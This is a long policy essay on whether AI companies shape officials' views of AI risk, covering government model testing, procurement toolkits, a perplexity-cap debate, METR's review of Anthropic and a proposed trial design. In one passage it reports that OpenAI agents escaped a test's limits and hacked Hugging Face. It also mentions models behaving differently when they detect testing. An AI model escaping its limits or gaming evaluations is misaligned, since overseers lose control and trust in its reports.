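Company influence could plausibly explain the overlap, because companies published their lists first and some of the people who later ran government testing had worked for them. But officials had worried about biological weapons long before chatbots existed, and some were already thinking about AI. A Swiss government laboratory that specialises in chemical and biological threats invited a small American drug-discovery company to consider how people could misuse its software. In under six hours, the software proposed 40,000 molecules that its makers predicted would be toxic, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers published their account in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

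A year earlier, a national commission had warned the US government that AI could help attackers engineer pathogens and improve cyberattacks. This warning is weaker evidence that officials form their own views of AI risk, because Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

President Biden's executive order on AI came six weeks after Anthropic's policy and before OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's. It covered models that could help non-experts make weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. Officials could hardly have copied the order from the two later policies, though they had been talking to the companies for months.

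Some of the dangers have also become real. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to a committee chair's letter to the AI minister in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). After that, an official would have good reason to put cyberattacks and loss of control near the top of a threat model, regardless of who taught her.

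Politicians played a large part in deciding what governments left out. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In the United States, official guidance from 2024 listed harmful bias among 12 risks of generative AI. The next year, the Trump administration ordered changes to the government's main guide to AI risk, including removing references to diversity and misinformation. Both governments presented these decisions as their own priorities. Companies may have lobbied for them, but the decisions can be explained without company courses or toolkits.

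The law can shape companies' priorities too. Chalkidis and Søgaard, who say their explanations rest heavily on their own perceptions, suggest that companies pay attention to discrimination partly because anti-discrimination laws require it. California's civil rights rules also cover automated hiring tools, so an official who reads only SB 53 would underestimate what the state regulates.

The EU code offers better evidence that companies influenced the list itself. Birhane and colleagues write that each stage of drafting weakened the code, until protections for human rights were optional. The first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the dangers that companies would have to assess. By March 2025, the third draft had moved it to a list of extra risks for companies to consider. Under the final code, companies should consider fundamental rights when they look for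 other risks, but discrimination is not one of the four dangers they must always assess.

Companies had argued for a narrower code, and the drafters held separate workshops with them. But hundreds of academics, campaigners and other experts also took part, and independent experts wrote the text. The drafters also had a legal reason to cut discrimination from the list of systemic risks. Under the AI Act, "systemic risk" covers only dangers specific to the most capable models, and a simple hiring program can discriminate too. Birhane and colleagues did not try to measure how much capture occurs. A researcher could get closer to an answer by comparing each change between drafts with the written comments and counting how often the drafters made a change that only companies had requested.

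SB 53 also followed an earlier California bill that would have required independent audits and a way to shut models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed that bill in 2024, and the governor vetoed it. SB 53 has neither requirement, and their absence looks more like the result of open lobbying than of anything officials were taught in a class.

Companies have the clearest influence on the thresholds for unacceptable risk. Suppose two companies each find that their model raises a novice's chance of making a dangerous pathogen from 1 percent to 3 percent. One company's framework treats a tripling as unacceptable, while the other's allows any rise of less than five percentage points. Both companies could comply with SB 53 if they published their frameworks honestly and followed them. Lawmakers may have left the thresholds open for the sensible reason that nobody knows the right ones. Still, an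 official who has only the company's framework can check whether the company followed it, but has little basis for saying that its threshold is too lenient.

### Government tests and company models

Governments can build their own tests instead of using companies' tests. In 2024 Britain's institute released Inspect, free software for evaluating AI models. Each evaluation has a set of tasks, a method for having the model attempt them, and a way of scoring the answers. Anyone can read and change the code. Evaluators outside government have adopted Inspect, including METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models.

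Control over the test method matters because small choices can greatly change the result. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of breaking into a practice computer on each attempt. It will usually fail if the test allows one attempt, but with ten independent attempts it has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A company that wants its model to look safe might prefer one attempt, while a real attacker could keep trying. A government with its own testing software can choose the number of attempts and explain its choice.

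Tests run on government software can still reflect companies' choices about what to measure. The public collection of tests written for Inspect includes several that OpenAI designed, such as one for writing code. These are useful for comparing models, and the institute also designs its own tests for the most serious dangers. But an agency that took all its tests from the public collection would still depend on others to decide which abilities matter, even if its software were independent.

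The harder problem is getting a suitable version of the model. An evaluator who tests the public version may find that it refuses to answer questions about weapons. That shows the refusals work against those questions, but it is weak evidence of what the model knows or what someone could extract with a cleverer prompt. To find out, the evaluator needs a version without the refusals, which usually only the company can supply. The evaluator also needs enough time before release for a bad result to make a difference.

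Britain has relied on companies' cooperation to test their models. In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a minister told MPs on 3 December that the institute "maintains strong relationships" with developers and still tests the most capable models before deployment. Officials therefore have a reason to avoid arguing with a company that could stop cooperating, although no public evidence shows that the institute has softened a finding to keep its access. In its September letter, the House of Commons asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face attack, and how confident the government was in the companies' own safety tests.

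The EU has had the power to demand access since August, which gives it more leverage, but a small unit could still rely on the company to explain which version of a model it has received and how to get the best performance from it. The British government says its institute will publish details of new international technical standards before a G20 meeting in Miami, so choices that British testers make now could affect officials in countries that have never tested a model.

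### A guide to buying AI

Many more officials will buy AI than will test a model for dangerous knowledge of biology. In 2020 the World Economic Forum, which brings together business and political leaders, published a toolkit for government buyers, *AI Procurement in a Box*. Its authors included staff from Deloitte, which sells technology advice, and Splunk, which sells data-analysis software. The British government worked on the project and published its own guidelines, which closely matched the toolkit's.

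The toolkit advises officials to describe the problem they want to solve rather than specify a product. It also advises them to weigh risks against public benefits, look for bias and gaps in the data, make someone accountable for the system and give vendors a fair chance to compete. An official who followed this advice would ask AI companies awkward questions. The toolkit also pays more attention to discrimination than the frameworks for advanced models do.

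Some of the advice could also suit the companies that sell AI. If officials describe only the problem they want solved, an unfamiliar supplier can offer a better idea, but officials with little technical knowledge may then let the bidders decide what counts as a good solution. The toolkit also recommends working with the supplier throughout the system's life to share knowledge and keep assessing its risks. This should help officials catch faults that appear after the purchase, but it also favours long relationships and continuing payments, and the supplier may end up assessing its own product.

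The toolkit's influence on British guidance is well documented because the government helped write both. Its effect on purchases is much harder to establish without comparing contracts from offices that used it with those from similar offices that didn't.

Officials can also write toolkits without vendors. The GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that the city of San José started in 2023, shares templates for AI policies and contracts. One template is a fact sheet where vendors describe their system's training data, performance and known weaknesses. The government benefits from choosing the questions, but it still needs some way to check the answers. OpenAI plans to test tools with national security overseers, who would be in a weaker position if the company also chose which records to show and how to present them.

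### OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about the yardstick

In late 2026 two companies argued in public about how to measure the power of their models. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers base shared safety standards partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November in an essay calling for limits on how far AI may surpass people.

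In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, often part of a word. If the model always gives the correct piece a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. With a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4. Companies often report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

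According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a level of loss and not go below it until they could monitor their models well enough. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman didn't say in their essay where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

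Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but objected that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of ability, according to The Rupture Brief. Kaplan warned that if developers capped only pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

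Independent researchers had already raised the same problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that pretraining had improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 might therefore have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made in that time. Mowshowitz still thought perplexity was useful and asked every developer to publish it.

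In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used downloadable models to estimate how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. Among models with the same perplexity, ability rose 52 percent as fast as among the best downloadable models overall. If the most advanced private models behave similarly, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure whether they do, especially since a cap would push companies to look harder for other improvements.

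Officials would also struggle to compare companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code. Keeping test material private makes sense, because a model that has seen it in training would score too well. But if two companies report a loss of 0.8, one may have chosen code that is easier to predict, and nobody outside the companies can tell.

Governments already use a measure with some of the same weaknesses, the amount of computing used in training. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were assuming more advanced AI would come from larger-scale pretraining, just as companies were turning to other methods. California's total also includes later training, but the same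 amount of computing can improve a model more at one stage than at another, according to Epoch AI, a research group.

Kaplan had a commercial reason to criticize a competitor's idea, and his criticism was valid. But even officials who heard from both companies might have missed objections that neither had reason to raise. Pachocki and Kaplan were debating how to measure a model's general ability, and officials could not tell from either loss or Anthropic's index whether a model discriminates or makes its users dependent on it.

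### An outsider checks Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has a threshold for how much AI is speeding up the company's research, because models that help build their successors could improve faster than people can check them. Its public risk report in August 2026 put the speed-up at less than double. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a private version gave a central estimate of just under double but described a higher figure as plausible.

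The difference became known because Anthropic had let METR read the private version. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An official who had read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

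METR's access was unusually good. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the assessment for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied the company's internal data. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free access to the company's models, mostly to analyse data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but said 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising.

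The measurements still came partly from Anthropic. Using the company's own index of ability, METR found that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, or 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from all developers. METR also relied on other evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

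This is a serious reason, since helping other companies move faster could increase the danger that METR was assessing. Secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell how much each reason influenced a particular redaction. METR was at least free to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence.

By contrast, the earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal report. Anthropic made no redactions, although it could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. Two reviews are too few to establish a pattern, but evaluators who see more confidential information will naturally have more that they can't publish.

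On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business and science committee, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a good reason for not publishing the evidence did not justify withholding it from a committee that could read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

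## Is there direct evidence that AI companies have shifted officials' view of risk?

Researchers have interviewed policy experts, coded news stories and counted the sources in public comments to learn how AI companies influence government. None of these studies asked officials what they thought of AI's dangers before and after a company taught them, so none can show that the teaching changed their minds. One large study surveyed American public servants before and after AI courses, but its main results are about confidence in using AI.

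### Seventeen interviews about influence

Wei and colleagues showed each of their experts a list of channels through which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The table gives the number of interviews in which experts named each channel. The right-hand column only illustrates how the channel might appear in help for officials.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Possible form in a course or secondment |
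|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | A workshop on which AI risks matter most |
| Advocacy | 13 | A briefing that ends with a view on a bill |
| Academic capture | 10 | A professor with company funding teaches the class |
| Information management | 9 | A lesson that includes only the successful tests |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to a famous engineer |
| Media capture | 7 | A sponsored article on the reading list |
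| Donations and gifts | 4 | Free travel or an invitation to speak |
| Information overload | 1 | More technical detail than anyone can check |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | No obvious equivalent |

These are opinions about influence, mostly from people who watched it from outside. Only two of the 17 interviews were with people from government, one current and one former congressional staffer, and none was with a regulator. Wei and colleagues also excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so no interviewee could describe what a company hoped to achieve with a workshop. The interviews took place in early 2024, before OpenAI and Anthropic launched most of the programmes they now offer.

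Training wasn't a separate item on the list, but one expert described something close to it, saying that companies hold workshops and presentations for policymakers that frame which harms from AI are "salient". Another thought the attention to chatbots and image generators let police, military and surveillance uses go unnoticed, and that companies treated those uses as somebody else's problem. Both experts were describing what companies say, and neither reported that a workshop had changed an official's view of the risks.

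Some of the interviewees' answers count against the idea that officials have been captured. None of them suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as Kwak believes bank regulators did with finance. One instead blamed weak enforcement on ignorance, saying that technology companies broke some rules for as long as ten years because enforcers didn't understand what was happening. The interviewee gave racially targeted housing adverts on Facebook as an example.

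Another expert thought that extra technical staff, whom companies sometimes help to fund, made congressional offices less likely to support the most extreme kinds of regulation. This may be because these staff recognise rules that wouldn't work or because they have absorbed the industry's dislike of strict rules, but we can't tell which from an interview.

### 249 signs of capture in the news

Birhane and colleagues looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles about AI regulation. They drew 25 at random from stories they had already been sharing with one another. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. A Google News search for those periods produced 24,629 results. The researchers narrowed these to 683 Reuters stories with words such as "OpenAI", "summit" or "policy" in the title,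 picked out 181 relevant ones, and sampled the 75 from those.

The researchers found 249 instances of capture mechanisms, 79 in the 25 stories they had shared themselves (about 3.2 per story) and 170 in the 75 from Reuters (about 2.3 per story). The gap is much wider for some mechanisms. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the shared stories but only 3 percent of the Reuters stories, and the revolving door appeared in 24 percent of the shared stories and 5 percent of the Reuters stories. So how common a form of influence appears to be depends heavily on who chose the articles.

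The results also depend on who reads the articles. Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and had nothing in common on the remaining 35. The pairs then discussed their differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. Some disagreements were oversights, which discussion can fix, but a different pair of readers might have settled on different labels. Birhane and colleagues say they don't seek to measure how much capture occurs.

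Their list of 27 mechanisms doesn't include training officials or secondment. A secondment might fit under "revolving door", and a sponsored course under "funding and sponsorship of research and education", although that entry mostly concerns universities. The omission doesn't show that training is harmless, because the newest news stories studied date from March 2025 and few reporters would write about a webinar for procurement staff.

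The entry closest to a changed view of risk is "government adopting industry framing", which covers officials who repeat the industry's position and ignore others. It appeared most often alongside the argument that regulation hurts competitiveness, in eight articles. But a minister may worry about competitiveness because of slow growth or an approaching election. We can't tell whether a company caused that worry without knowing what the minister thought beforehand, which is rarely reported in news stories.

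### What reaches the regulator's desk

Public comments are better documented than workshops. Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments sent to 10 US federal agencies and analysed the 2,664 that were long enough to be substantive and weren't part of a mass campaign. Businesses cited fewer sources than most other organisations, but trade associations also submit evidence for industry, and they cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of companies. An official who hears a company's stories from the company itself may therefore get the legal case for its position from its trade association.

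In this part of the study, 38 of the 779 commenters made 55 percent of all the citations to a commenter's own material. They were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations, so heavy self-citation doesn't seem peculiar to AI companies.

None of this shows what officials did with the comments. Tran and colleagues cite Love's research on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text. Agencies often discuss a comment to reject it and protect the rule in court. So even a final rule that mentions a company's argument many times is poor evidence that the company persuaded anyone.

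*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that technical safety claims can steer oversight towards voluntary standards. This argument would be easier to test. A researcher could ask officials, before and after a lesson on safety testing, which safety requirements should be compulsory.

### What 250,000 trainees can tell us

InnovateUS, the nonprofit that trains American state and local staff, has data from far more officials than any of these studies. In October 2026 it published a report on what it learned from training 250,000 public servants. *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* (Blake, 2026) describes 106,300 survey responses from before a course and 67,002 from afterwards, collected between June 2024 and May 2026.

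Google's philanthropic arm helps fund InnovateUS and, according to InnovateUS (2023), had already given it $2 million before the 2024 grant. Silverman (2024), in *InnovateUS expands free, online AI training for public sector with Google.org support*, says that InnovateUS alone controls what it teaches and that funders have no influence on the content. Nothing suggests that Google wrote the survey.

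Before their first course, 51 percent of respondents had never used generative AI, and another 14 percent had tried it only outside work. Of those who didn't use it, 28 percent said it didn't apply to their job, 23 percent didn't know how, and 19 percent weren't sure they were allowed to. Afterwards, people reported more confidence, and beginners in particular could more easily imagine practical uses. As Blake notes, the report measured confidence and intentions, not whether people went on using AI or whether services improved. The respondents were also volunteers. These results have the same limits as Apolitical's and provide little evidence about which dangers officials took seriously.

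Comparing the two surveys is also a problem because for every 100 responses before a course there were only about 63 afterwards. Suppose 100 people start a course and 40 of them feel confident. If 37 people don't answer the second survey, and 32 of those 37 were not confident, then 35 of the remaining 63 are confident. The share who feel confident appears to rise from 40 to 56 percent, even though nobody's confidence has changed.

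Comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones would remove the distortion caused by people who leave. InnovateUS's research arm set out to do this. According to The GovLab's *Launching the Observatory of Public Sector AI*, it uses matched assessments to measure technical skill, confidence and ethical reasoning, and plans to follow people up after three to six months. Matched answers still couldn't separate the effect of a course from that of the news, because everyone in the sample took a course. InnovateUS would also need answers from similar officials who were still waiting for a place.

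### Complacency or scaremongering?

Critics make two different charges against AI companies. One is that they teach officials to play down harms that are already happening, such as discrimination, invented facts and leaks of private data. The other is that they teach officials to fear a distant catastrophe, so that governments write strict rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow.

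Companies accuse each other of scaremongering. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to capture regulation, and argued that people who warned of catastrophe were helping them. Meta was giving away its models at the time, and a strict licensing system might have stopped it from doing so. Wei and colleagues cite LeCun's comments among accusations of capture that seem to serve the accuser's interests. This apparent self-interest is a reason to be suspicious of the charge, but it doesn't make the charge false.

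Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that companies would get rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to limit competition, and one of those thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Wei and colleagues also cite reports that many companies that support regulation in public are much less keen in private. A company that was frightening officials to get strict rules would presumably support those rules in private too.

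This evidence favours the complacency charge, but only slightly. Scaremongering could also lead to weak rules, if officials spent so long preparing for a catastrophe that they neglected everyday harms. And a company that sells access to its models has more to gain from licensing rules than one that gives them away, so each charge could be true of some companies.

InnovateUS's writing is a small sample of what a trainer with company funding thinks. Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability*, a post that introduces the InnovateUS report, complains that people overlook practical uses of AI because they spend so much energy debating a possible catastrophe, which is the opposite of scaremongering. The post does take present harms seriously, and describes a child protection worker in Australia who used ChatGPT to help draft a court report, pasted in confidential family details and didn't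 notice that the chatbot's text understated signs of danger.

The post presents this as a risk of failing to train staff, and the worker had received no AI training. But the chatbot also produced a misleading account of a child's safety, and an overseer might want to ask its maker about that. A course could describe a harm accurately and in detail and still leave officials thinking of it as a user's mistake. Researchers should therefore ask officials who is responsible for a harm, as well as how serious it is. One blog post doesn't show what InnovateUS teaches.

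A third possibility is that most company training doesn't change officials' view of either kind of danger. OpenAI's published prompts for EU policy staff dealt with briefings and dashboards. Officials who take such a class might come to think of AI as office software and worry less about both dangers, or they might only learn to write briefings faster.

### Why a ranking isn't enough

Asking officials to rank AI's risks before and after a course wouldn't show which of the two charges, complacency or scaremongering, was right, because one risk can only move up the ranking if another moves down.

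Suppose an official rates the danger of discrimination at 70 out of 100 and the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons at 60. After a company's course, she ranks weapons above discrimination. Her ranking would change in the same way whether the course made her more afraid of weapons, raising that rating to 85, or less worried about discrimination, lowering that rating to 45.

Researchers should therefore collect ratings for each risk as well as a ranking. The ranking is still useful because an agency with time for only three investigations has to choose which risks to investigate. Researchers should look for these patterns by comparing officials who have taken the course with similar officials who haven't yet taken it.

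| If company training... | Ratings of present harms | Ratings of catastrophic risks | Faults missed when checking a safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| plays down present harms | Fall | Stay the same | More of those about present harms |
| spreads fear of catastrophe | Stay the same | Rise | No clear prediction |
| does both | Fall | Rise | More of those about present harms |
| makes AI seem like office software | Fall | Fall | More of every kind |
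| teaches officials to judge evidence | Could go either way | Could go either way | Fewer of every kind |

Ratings alone can't show whether an official has become more accurate, because nobody knows the correct rating for a biological attack. The last column of the table therefore needs an exercise with known answers. Some changes in ratings will have nothing to do with training. An official who became more worried about loss of control in the summer of 2026 may have read about the attack on Hugging Face. The comparison group can help separate the effect of such news from the effect of training, because its members will have read the same news.

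### A study that could tell them apart

A useful study would begin with officials who oversee AI, and analyse inspectors, buyers and rule-makers separately. Everyone would eventually take the course, but a lottery would decide whether they went in January, May or September. Everyone would rate the risks before January and again in April, August and December. In April, the January group could be compared with everyone still waiting. In August, the first two groups could be compared with the September group, which would still be untrained. Ash and colleagues relied on similar differences in timing among judges, but had to assume that the timing was partly random, which a lottery would ensure.

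Comparing officials who took the course with those waiting to take it shows the course's effect, but not whether the company's involvement mattered. Any course about AI might make officials worry more about hacking. So half of each group should take the company's course, and the other half should take a course of the same length on the same subjects, taught by people with no commercial interest in AI. If both courses changed officials' ratings in the same way, the change would more likely be due to the subject than to the company's involvement.

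In the exercise, each official would have 90 minutes to list the faults in a fictional company's safety report. The researchers would have planted six. Three might concern present harms: the company tested its chatbot only in English, never compared error rates between men and women, and kept users' private messages in its logs without saying why. The other three might concern catastrophic misuse or loss of control: the model had only one attempt at each hacking task, the testers used only a version that refuses dangerous requests, and nobody checked whether the model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested.

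Some reports should have no planted faults, because an official who objects to everything would find all six in a bad report. An official who finds five of the six but raises eight false alarms about a good report hasn't become a better inspector.

The markers shouldn't know which course an official took, or whether an answer came from before or after it. They also need a detailed answer key and some practice. Birhane and colleagues' coders had frequent discussions and a set of written definitions, but at first their codes still didn't overlap on a third of the articles. If two markers disagreed that often about whether an official had spotted a fault, the study would mostly measure differences between the markers.

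Officials may also give the answers they think their teachers want, so a university or an audit office should run the exercise. It should do so at least a month after the course, without mentioning the course. Repeating it six months later would show whether any effect lasted.

### How many officials would it take?

Suppose the main question is whether an official puts a cyberattack among the three most urgent AI risks. Half of untrained officials do, and the company's course raises that to 60 percent. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. Those choices put the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 into the standard formula:

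people in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)²

The answer is about 384, and a slightly more exact version gives 388, so the study needs about 390 officials in each group, or 780 in all. That is more than twenty times the 36 people in the EU unit that evaluates AI models. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the two percentages, so detecting a shift half as large, from 50 to 55 percent, would take about four times as many people.

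The study would need even more people if the lottery picks whole offices, which may be necessary to stop trained officials from sharing the lessons with colleagues still waiting for the training. People in one office tend to think alike, so 20 of them provide less information than 20 strangers. With offices of 20 and a modest correlation of 0.05 between colleagues' answers, the study would need 1.95 times as many people, or about 760 in each group.

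Mass programmes could easily meet these numbers. InnovateUS has enough learners to detect a shift of one or two percentage points. A trial on clerks in these programmes would be cheap and worth doing, particularly to see whether training in AI use makes people trust chatbots more or less. But it couldn't replace a trial on overseers, because clerks' opinions about biological weapons don't affect safety tests.

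### Designs for a small team

Researchers can get more information from each official by asking for ratings out of 100 instead of yes-or-no answers. An official who moves a cyberattack from tenth place to fourth can count as unchanged on a yes-or-no question, but ratings would show the move. A shift from 50 to 60 percent answering yes is roughly equal to a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in ratings, which takes about 250 people in each group to detect. If researchers also adjust for each person's earlier rating, and the two ratings have a correlation of 0.7, they need only about 130 people in each group.

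Ten agencies could reach that total by supplying 26 officials each. Each agency would hold its own lottery, so that the study would not compare a British inspector with a Korean one, and the researchers would then combine the results. All ten would have to use the same exercise and keep it secret until the last agency had finished.

A single agency can still detect a large effect. In a team of 36, half could take the company's course while the other half waits. Each official would check 20 short case files before the course and 20 different ones afterwards, with one fault planted in each file. If officials find about half the faults, and the course's effect varies by about 10 percentage points from person to person, the study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of roughly 18 points. It would probably miss a change of 10 points, so a result of "no significant effect" would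 rule out only a drastic change.

Researchers would also have to choose their main measures in advance. If they test for changes in officials' views of ten separate risks, and each test is independent and has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 percent. Two averages, one for present harms and one for catastrophic risks, would be enough to tell complacency from scaremongering.

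In a team of six or eight, statistics won't help much, but comparing documents from before and after a course might. Before the course, the team would write down its threat model for a system it expects to inspect and the tests it would demand. Afterwards it would revise both and record a reason for every change. An outside reviewer could then check whether each reason rests on evidence the team could have found elsewhere, on something only the company could know, or only on the company's word. If the team dropped a test for discrimination because an engineer said it was unreliable, and nobody could produce the data, the reviewer would have found a decision that changed because of the course, and could ask the company for the data before the inspection began.

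## When should governments accept the help, and with what safeguards?

Agencies have to answer companies' offers now, long before anyone finishes a trial large enough to show how company training affects overseers. They should usually accept lessons in using AI and information that only a system's maker has. They should refuse help deciding how safe a system must be. The safeguards should depend on what an official will do with the help, although most ethics rules are based on its monetary value.

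### What a refusal would cost

An official who doesn't understand a system can't question its maker well. Suppose a company reports that its model refused 98 percent of dangerous requests. An inspector who has never seen such a test may just write the figure down, but one who has heard an engineer explain it can ask who wrote the requests, whether anyone tried rewording them, and what information the model provided in the other 2 percent. She could learn this elsewhere, but AI companies test their models constantly and know from experience where the tests go wrong.

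Only the company knows which faults it fixed before release, which tests it abandoned and what its users complain about. It may also be the first to notice that a new model has made an old test useless, and a university course written last year can't cover that. The offshore oil inspectors had plenty of contact with industry but no colleagues who could check what it told them.

If an agency turns down a company's course, its officials may get no training. Suppose a typical AI system has ten faults, two of them of a kind that its maker tends to overlook. An untrained inspector finds half of each kind, which is four ordinary faults and one overlooked fault. The company's course teaches her to find seven of the ordinary faults, but she stops looking for the kind that the company overlooks. She now finds three more ordinary faults but misses the overlooked one she would have found, so the public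 is worse off only if that fault does more than three times as much harm as an ordinary one. That is unlikely for a chatbot that drafts letters, but quite possible for a model that could help someone make a weapon.

Close ties to an industry don't necessarily make inspectors lenient either. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) reports three separate attitudes among Australian nursing home inspectors that people tend to lump together as capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems homes had in meeting the standards, and not being tough. Former senior managers from the industry tended to have less tough attitudes. Inspectors who hoped for an industry job were more likely to identify and sympathise with the industry.

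But these attitudes and career plans explained little about how toughly the inspectors enforced the rules. Makkai and Braithwaite conclude that capture depends on the situation and is not a lasting trait of people with industry connections. They call it a flawed policy to restrict hiring from the industry or moves into it.

This is good evidence that a sympathetic official can still enforce the rules, although it concerns officials' careers rather than training courses. A nursing home inspector can walk around and see the residents, while an AI inspector depends much more on what the company shows her. A friendly attitude could therefore matter more in AI, because it may affect how hard she pushes to see the rest. The tougher nursing home inspectors were also more likely to leave the agency, so an agency can become more lenient even if nobody in it changes their mind.

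### Keeping companies out

Tobacco control has one of the strictest safeguards. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests. The article's guidelines (WHO, 2013) advise governments to deal with tobacco companies only when strictly necessary to regulate them, and in public whenever possible. They also advise governments to refuse the companies' help with drafting laws and to keep company employees off committees that set health policy. Officials should accept no gifts or services from the industry, so a government that followed the guidelines would refuse a tobacco company's free course for customs officers.

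Few governments have gone that far. In *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?*, Fooks, Smith and colleagues compared the records of 155 countries with 24 of the recommendations. By January 2015 the countries had put only 16 percent of them into practice, although poor records may mean the true figure was higher. The measures governments took because of the treaty typically covered only the health ministry, so companies could still approach other departments.

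*2025 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (Assunta and Dela Rosa, 2025) reports that tobacco companies still target finance, trade and agriculture ministries, and that ministers and members of parliament accepted paid study visits to the companies' facilities. Assunta and Dela Rosa work for a group that campaigns against the industry. The *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025) shows worse scores than before in 46 countries and better scores in 34.

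Countries that resist the tobacco industry seem to have stronger policies. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes Britain as one of the countries that apply Article 5.3 most fully and as having some of the most advanced tobacco policies. Across 30 countries, *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures* found weaker tobacco control where the industry interfered more. But a government determined to reduce smoking will probably both exclude the companies and pass strict laws, so neither finding shows that exclusion produced the laws. New Zealand fell from 2nd to 53rd place in the index after a new government reversed its tobacco policies, which suggests that the safeguard depends on political support.

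*Implementing the World Health Organization* (Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports on group discussions with 258 officials and campaigners in 17 Indian states that had adopted their own Article 5.3 policies. Participants thought the policies had reduced visible interference by the tobacco industry and helped some agencies refuse its money. However, in nine of the states, mainly health officials knew the policy existed, and several of the committees meant to oversee the policies were inactive. The researchers and their partners in tobacco control briefed participants on the industry's interference before each discussion, which may have encouraged favourable answers.

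Birhane and colleagues draw lessons for AI from tobacco, and call for separating public and private interests and for binding rules on contact between government and industry. But the tobacco guidelines assume a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry and public health. AI differs from tobacco because many governments now rely on it to do their work, and its makers sometimes want the same things as the public, such as models that don't invent facts. Two of the tobacco rules would still suit AI well. Governments could refuse companies' offers to draft laws or safety thresholds, and could publish a record of their meetings with companies. Both rules would allow a company's engineers to explain to officials how a model works.

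### Company money without company control

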